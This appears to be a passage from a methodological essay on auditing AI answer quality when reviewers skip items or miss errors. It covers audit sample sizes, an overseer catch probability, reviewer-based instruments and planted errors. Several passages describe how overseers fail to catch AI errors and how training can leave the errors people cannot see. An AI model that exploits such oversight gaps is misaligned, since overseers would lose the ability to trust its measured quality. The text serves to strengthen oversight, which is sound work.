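Random selection no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate if reviewers skip the answers they find difficult. Suppose 540 of 1,000 answers are good and a developer draws 200 at random. On average, the draw contains 108 good answers and 92 bad ones. If reviewers judge all the good answers but skip half of the bad ones because they find them confusing, 108 of the 154 completed reviews are of good answers, which is 70% rather than the true 54%. Kim's design would fail too, unless the automatic ratings happened to identify the answers that reviewers skip.

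Unless the developer logs every draw, including those without a verdict, nobody will know that some answers were never judged. Here the log shows that 46 of the 200 draws have no verdict, so the share of good answers in the sample lies between 108/200 (54%) and 154/200 (77%). The developer can then send a random half of the 46 to a more experienced panel. If the panel judges all 23 to be bad, the estimate becomes 54%, which is correct.

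Following up on a random sample of the skipped answers also takes less work than replacing them with new ones. Replacements would restore the sample to 200, but reviewers would skip the difficult ones too, so the estimate would stay at 70%.

### What an audit costs

An *audit sample* is a set of items that the developer draws at random, with known probability, and checks completely. Its margin of error depends on its size and hardly at all on the number of answers it represents. For a share p and n independent checks, the 95% margin is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half.

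| Answers audited | Largest 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

An audit of 400 answers has a margin of error of about 5 points at worst, however many ratings users have volunteered. The Facebook vaccination survey was off by 17 points even with 250,000 respondents a week. The 400 answers should come from different conversations. If they come from only 40, the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that similarity within conversations could make the real margin much wider.

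Volunteered ratings can still save some work if they are correct. If users have rated 20% of the answers, the developer can spend all 400 checks on the other 80%, which reduces the margin of error for the whole set to 0.8 × 4.9, or 3.9 points. At the 0.6% response rate of Google's coding assistant, the ratings would save almost no work.

Audits are less efficient for rare errors. If 8 of 400 audited answers contain a dangerous mistake, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%. Sampling more heavily from answers that a monitor flags as risky can help, as long as the other answers keep a known chance of selection.

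An audit also measures the catch probability π. The earlier system had an accuracy of 60%, but overseers caught only one in ten of its errors, so it avoided the rejected option on 96% of questions and its accuracy was estimated at 88%. An audit of 400 of these questions would, on average, find 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones, and the overseers would have rejected 16 of the wrong ones. The audit would therefore put accuracy at 60%, plus or minus 4.8 points, and π at 16/160, or 10%.

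The estimate of π is rough, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 16%. If the developer used that interval to correct the larger set of rejections, with 1 − q = 0.04, the accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 74%, so the developer should use the audit's own figure for accuracy. The estimate of π is more useful for finding out which errors overseers miss. If they catch 15 of 60 wrong dosages but only 1 of 100 invented references, the developer knows that false references may be common even when overseers rarely complain about them. Since training can change π, the developer needs a new audit for each version of the system.

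### Using differences between reviewers

Sometimes a developer can't choose which answers to check, and several reviewers choose instead. If each reviewer receives a random share of the answers, differences in which answers they choose to check can serve as an instrument. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) analyse this approach for selective labels in bail, lending and hiring in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*.

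Suppose reviewers quickly read AI answers and decide which to send for a full expert check. Each reviewer receives 500 randomly chosen answers.

| Reviewer | Sent for a full check | Found to be bad | Worst-case range for the share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 150 | 30–70% |
| Ben | 100 | 70 | 14–94% |

Ana is stricter, in the sense that she sends more answers for checking. Her extra 200 checks found 80 more bad answers than Ben's did. If those 200 are typical, 80/200 = 40% of all answers are bad. With more reviewers or with recorded features x, the general formula is

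P(bad | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x),

where Z identifies the reviewer, D is 1 if the answer gets a full check, and Y is 1 if it is bad.

Three conditions make the reviewer a valid instrument. First, reviewers must differ in how often they send answers for checking. Second, their assignment must be unrelated to the quality of the answers, which random assignment ensures. Third, a reviewer's strictness may affect which answers are checked but not the results, so every check must apply the same standard. This fails if Ana and Ben deliver the final verdicts themselves and Ana judges the same answer more harshly than Ben.

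These conditions don't justify the figure of 40%. As Chen, Li and Mao show, the formula also requires that the difference between reviewers' checking rates be uncorrelated with the hidden features that make an answer bad. They describe three cases in which this holds:

- The recorded features already contain everything that predicts whether an answer is bad.
- The hidden influences on reviewers' decisions are independent of the hidden influences on quality.
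- All reviewers respond to hidden features in the same way, so that Ana's chance of checking an answer exceeds Ben's by the same number of percentage points for every kind of answer with the same recorded features.

They consider the requirement too strong for many applications. It would fail if Ana were better than Ben at noticing suspicious answers. A third reviewer can expose the problem. Suppose Carla also sends 300 of her 500 answers for checking, but 210 of those 300 are bad. Comparing her with Ben gives (210 − 70)/200 = 70% bad answers instead of 40%. Unless sampling error explains the difference, the two figures can't both be right.

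Without the extra requirement, the developer can still calculate bounds. As with the randomly assigned rating requests, the true share must lie within every reviewer's worst-case range. Carla's range is 42% to 82%, and the three ranges overlap from 42% to 70%. The lower limit comes from Carla, who finds the most bad answers, and the upper limit comes from Ana, who confirms the most good ones.

Chen, Li and Mao also train classifiers to do well in the worst case within such bounds. They tested these classifiers on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, and ten simulated loan officers decided which records were visible. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring selection, because the officers also used hidden information. The worst-case method was more accurate, and its advantage grew as the hidden information became more important. It outperformed the method based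 on the exact formula even in data where the formula was valid, perhaps because a ratio of two estimated covariances is unstable.

Instruments are also useless if they barely affect who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomly varied whether people received an advance postcard, how long the study's title was, where the political questions appeared and whether a prepaid incentive was visible. None of these had a detectable effect on response (p = 0.418), so the researchers didn't use them as instruments. A developer should likewise confirm that reviewers differ before relying on their differences.

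### Errors that auditors cannot recognize

All these designs change which answers people examine, but they still depend on people's ability to judge those answers. Suppose 160 of 400 audited answers are wrong and auditors recognize only 120 of them. The estimated error rate would be 30% instead of 40%, and a larger audit would narrow the uncertainty around 30% without correcting the bias. The missed errors also make users look more alert than they are. If users caught 16 of the 160 errors and auditors recognized all 16, the estimated π would be 16/120, or 13%, instead of 16/160, or 10%.

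Kim's design treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't deal with unreliable reviewers. Farahat found that even an apparently factual benchmark could be wrong. Of the postings that the language model seemed to have mislabelled as remote, 86% were remote according to their text, and the employer's database entry was wrong.

Some questions may have no single correct verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied ratings of toxic comments, where raters may reasonably accept both "yes" and "no" but have to pick one. They compared five commercial language models as judges. When they chose a judge the usual way, by its agreement with a single human label per item, it performed 34% worse than the judge they chose after allowing for several reasonable verdicts. They suggest asking raters to mark every verdict they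 find reasonable. This separates ambiguity from error, but it doesn't correct an auditor who is confidently wrong.

A developer can estimate how often auditors miss errors by planting some in good answers, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did to test automatic judges. The estimate applies to the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. It may understate how often auditors miss the errors a trained system still makes, particularly if training has already removed the ones people can see.
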